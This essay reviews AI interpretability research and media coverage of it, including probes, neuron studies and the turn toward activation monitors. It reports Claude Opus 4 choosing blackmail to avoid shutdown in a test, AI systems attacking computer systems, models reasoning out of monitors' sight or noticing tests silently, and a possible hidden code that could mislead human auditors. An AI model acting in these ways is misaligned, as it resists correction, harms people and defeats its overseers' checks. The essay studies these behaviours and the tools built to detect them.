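In Vox's second episode, Piper and Samuel had no model to sell, and they questioned the companies' motives more sharply than Frazier or Goldstein did. But the episode is weaker because neither had done interpretability research and it describes no experiment on the inside of a network. Vox also had a connection to Anthropic, since Bowman was working there.

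Journalists could combine the two approaches by interviewing a company researcher and then someone who knows the methods but works elsewhere. Such people aren't hard to find. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern University and several non-profit groups wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Batson and Lindsey. An independent interviewer also helps, but only to a limited extent. Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* has an outside presenter, Hannah Fry, but the company commissions it. 80,000 Hours interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda on its own programme, where he praised probes as a "really boring technique" that works. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to detect one kind of information in a network's activations.

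Outside researchers can't examine Claude's internal activity because its weights are private, but they can look for the same planning in models with public weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. The probes predicted the coming rhyme well from activity at the line break in larger models, but much less well in smaller ones. That fits the Claude result, but a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

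Two other studies fit less well. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the models they tested began the second line "with little planning". About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active and eventually led to the rhyme. This is roughly the improvisation that Batson had expected from Claude. The paper also counts in favour of Anthropic's staff as sources, because Ameisen, a core contributor to the original study, helped to publish a result that limits how widely its findings apply.

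Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to redirect rhymes in open models by adding a word at the line break, as Anthropic had done. In 703 of 720 samples, the model wrote the word at the start of the line and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

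Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. That seems fair, since Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan where these models don't. Only Anthropic can run the second test on Claude.

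## Whether it is true that nobody understands AI

In the title of the first episode, Vox claims that even AI's creators don't understand it. This could mean that nobody can see inside the system, that nobody can say what its individual parts do, or that nobody can explain how the parts together produce an answer.

### What "black box" can mean

At a university's AI Day in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how models like GPT and Claude work. The options included mathematicians, employees of the big AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton. Shoshany's slide gave his answer, which was that no one does and that AIs are black boxes. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes sitting quietly through this, shortly before arguing in a three-minute talk that AI is not a black box.

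Henry agrees that nobody fully understands these systems, but he says it is possible to look inside them. A customer using a company's model sees only the text they send and the text they get back, but anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped the wiring of its 302 neurons in the 1980s, and they still argue about what that wiring does.

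Bowman told Hassenfeld that a person could look inside an AI system and see numbers flipping, but that nobody could label the parts or concisely explain the whole. Since then, researchers have made a lot of progress on labelling the parts, at least in models with public weights, but they still can't explain the whole.

### Salvaggio on the uses of mystery

Some critics instead dislike the phrase because it suits the companies. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that nobody can trace how a model gets particular correlations from its training data, but complains that the industry inflates this gap in knowledge until a text generator seems to have a mysterious inner life.

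The essay's main example is a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the prompt revealed that an engineer planned to shut the model down and implied that he was cheating on his spouse. The set-up left the model two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and 84 percent of its responses described blackmail. Salvaggio thinks the model was continuing a story about blackmail that the prompt had set up, and that there was no moral reasoning for a black box to conceal.

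Salvaggio also separates interpretability from transparency. A company could publish its training data, its criteria for judging that data, and the hidden instructions it gives its chatbot without understanding a single neuron. Alondra Nelson, a social scientist, made a similar argument in a 2026 talk. According to *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nelson thinks the industry deliberately blurs the line between what nobody can know and what companies know but withhold. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, treats such secrecy as a policy decision to be challenged on its merits.

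This is a good objection to how people use the phrase, but a gap in understanding remains. Even if Anthropic published everything on Salvaggio's list, outsiders still couldn't tell from it how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The explanation of the blackmail test is also too loose. "It continued the story" fits the other 16 percent as well as it fits the 84 percent, because plenty of stories have assistants who behave decently. It also can't settle whether the model took the emails as real or recognised a test, which greatly affects what the result means.

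### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often don't need the black box. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she describes working on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison, using messy records that went back to the 1880s. A black-box method recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. The simple models ended up more accurate.

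Rudin and her collaborators have since proved that, under quite general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Suppose, for example, that a lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans. The complicated model gets 81 percent right, and a short checklist gets 80 percent. With so few loans, luck typically moves a score near 80 percent by about 1.3 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.013). The lender therefore has little reason to think the complicated model is better, and can use the checklist.

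This probably doesn't extend to language models. Text is noisy too, since nobody can predict every next word, but developers have an enormous amount of it. Over a billion words, the same formula gives about 0.001 of a percentage point, so even a tiny real advantage can be detected. Complexity has real advantages here because the next word can depend on grammar, arithmetic, or something a character did three pages earlier. The obvious readable alternative is a table of which word tends to follow which, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words it has 2.5 billion entries. A table based on the previous two words has 125 trillion entries and still leaves out what the character did three pages earlier.

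Rudin's examples are loans, criminal risk and healthcare, which are more relevant to Vox's second episode than to ChatGPT. Ranking job applicants looks much like ranking borrowers. If Amazon had used a short points system, anyone could have checked whether the word "women's" lowered an applicant's score. Researchers studying a chatbot have no such simple substitute for the network, so they have to work out what its parts do.

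### Ninety percent and a hundredth of one percent

In October 2026 an argument broke out over how much progress researchers had made. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons and was now at Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron in this model can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. The 2023 project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

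Cammarata thinks the field, himself included, misread its early evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now believes it was detecting a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary. He also watched neurons develop during training and found that they tend to start with one idea and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for a random mixture.

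If he's right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle them first. But the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata sees these as offshoots of a single job, but a stricter judge might count three. He acknowledges this, and kept a number in the essay partly because early readers felt lost without one.

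Replies to the essay were unenthusiastic. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his objection that the work uses the word "readable" too loosely.

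Cammarata's figure is about 9,000 times Hilton's, but both could be roughly right. Cammarata is counting parts that a person can label. Hilton seems to be judging how much of the model's working anyone can explain, which also requires knowing how the parts combine. Even when researchers can label most parts, the chance that they can label every part behind an answer can be very low. Suppose an answer depends on 100 neurons, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of being able to label each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they can label all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. There's no sign that Hilton reached his figure this way, and an explanation can still be good with a few labels missing.

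Even with a full set of labels, researchers would still have to trace how the parts work together to explain the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they studied how Claude adds numbers. The count also covers only neurons, not the attention layers.

Real answers involve far more than 100 neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by silencing the weakest neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word) until the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more. So individual neurons could remain easy to interpret while the work of interpreting them together grows with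 the size of the model.

Potts's "hunch" was a fair description in October, but it is less fair now. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reported Goodfire's technical results. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model used the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. That model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage will usually be about something else.

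The results of a harder test were weaker but still respectable. The team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its output with values simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that their method could have repaired. They also concede that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

None of this quite meets the standard the field set for itself. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but returns to a 2021 paper that helped found the field. The goal in that paper was to explain harmful behaviour in models, and perhaps to anticipate it in models not yet built. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text falls short of that goal.

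### One neuron and two Johns

Anthropic published its own study of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), on 23 November 2026. It mostly supports what Cammarata said about a network's parts. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had usually studied what makes it fire.

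One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, fires for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks muddled if you consider only the topics it fires for, and an earlier automated description of it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent figure, which counts neuron poles rather than cases. A neuron could contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another without being counted. Shone and Dunlap also tried to make the model get facts wrong, and usually had to change many neurons. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the model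 had spread the fact across many neurons, but mostly not unrelated ones.

A companion paper, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests the neurons on practical safety problems. It reports that they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The paper also tests methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of these methods seem to hide the knowledge but leave it in place, which a tester who only asked the model questions could easily miss.

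### A dead salmon in the scanner

Some of these explanations might turn up even if there were nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because the scientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

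*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with BERT, an older language model, using entirely random weights, so the network had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, then searched for and found internal activity that matched whether a review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

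A standard correction would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the information it found is real. Random weights turn "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different strings of numbers, and a probe can learn which string goes with which kind of review. The sentiment was already in the text, and the probe, rather than the network, extracted it. Other teams have had similar results with sparse autoencoders, which find sensible-looking features in untrained networks.

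The paper's basic remedy is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, which takes little extra work, and report only what the trained network adds. When the paper applied this test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank a good deal.

It doesn't solve everything, because a trained network can also have several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose it reaches an answer by two routes, either of which would be enough. One researcher isolates the first route, sees that it produces the answer, and concludes that this is the full explanation. Another does the same with the second. Both experiments are sound, but each explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the other route.

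This problem affects the neuron studies less than it affects a bare probe. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much damage that did, so they know the model was using those neurons. But a neuron with random weights also fires on some words and not others, and an AI agent could probably write a plausible description of it. Tigges and colleagues do compare their neurons with random directions in the network's activity, which is a useful control, but they don't randomise the weights. Until someone tests the 90 percent figure against a network with random weights, it's reasonable to treat it as provisional.

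### From full explanation to monitoring

The dead salmon paper recommends judging explanations by what people can predict and control with them, and giving up the search for the one true account. The two best-known corporate teams have moved in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that their Google DeepMind group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work that it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

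One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that developers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so this check could miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

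One way to read activations is to translate them into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of activations and describes it in words. The second has to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild, which pushes the first copy to put as much information as it can into its description.

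When the team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Salvaggio's account of the blackmail test lacks this kind of information. The researchers backed up their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. In principle, the first copy could write "harbour" for every snapshot about tennis. If the second copy had learned the code, it would rebuild the snapshots perfectly, but a human reader would wrongly think they were about harbours. Both copies start out using "harbour" in its normal sense, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out.
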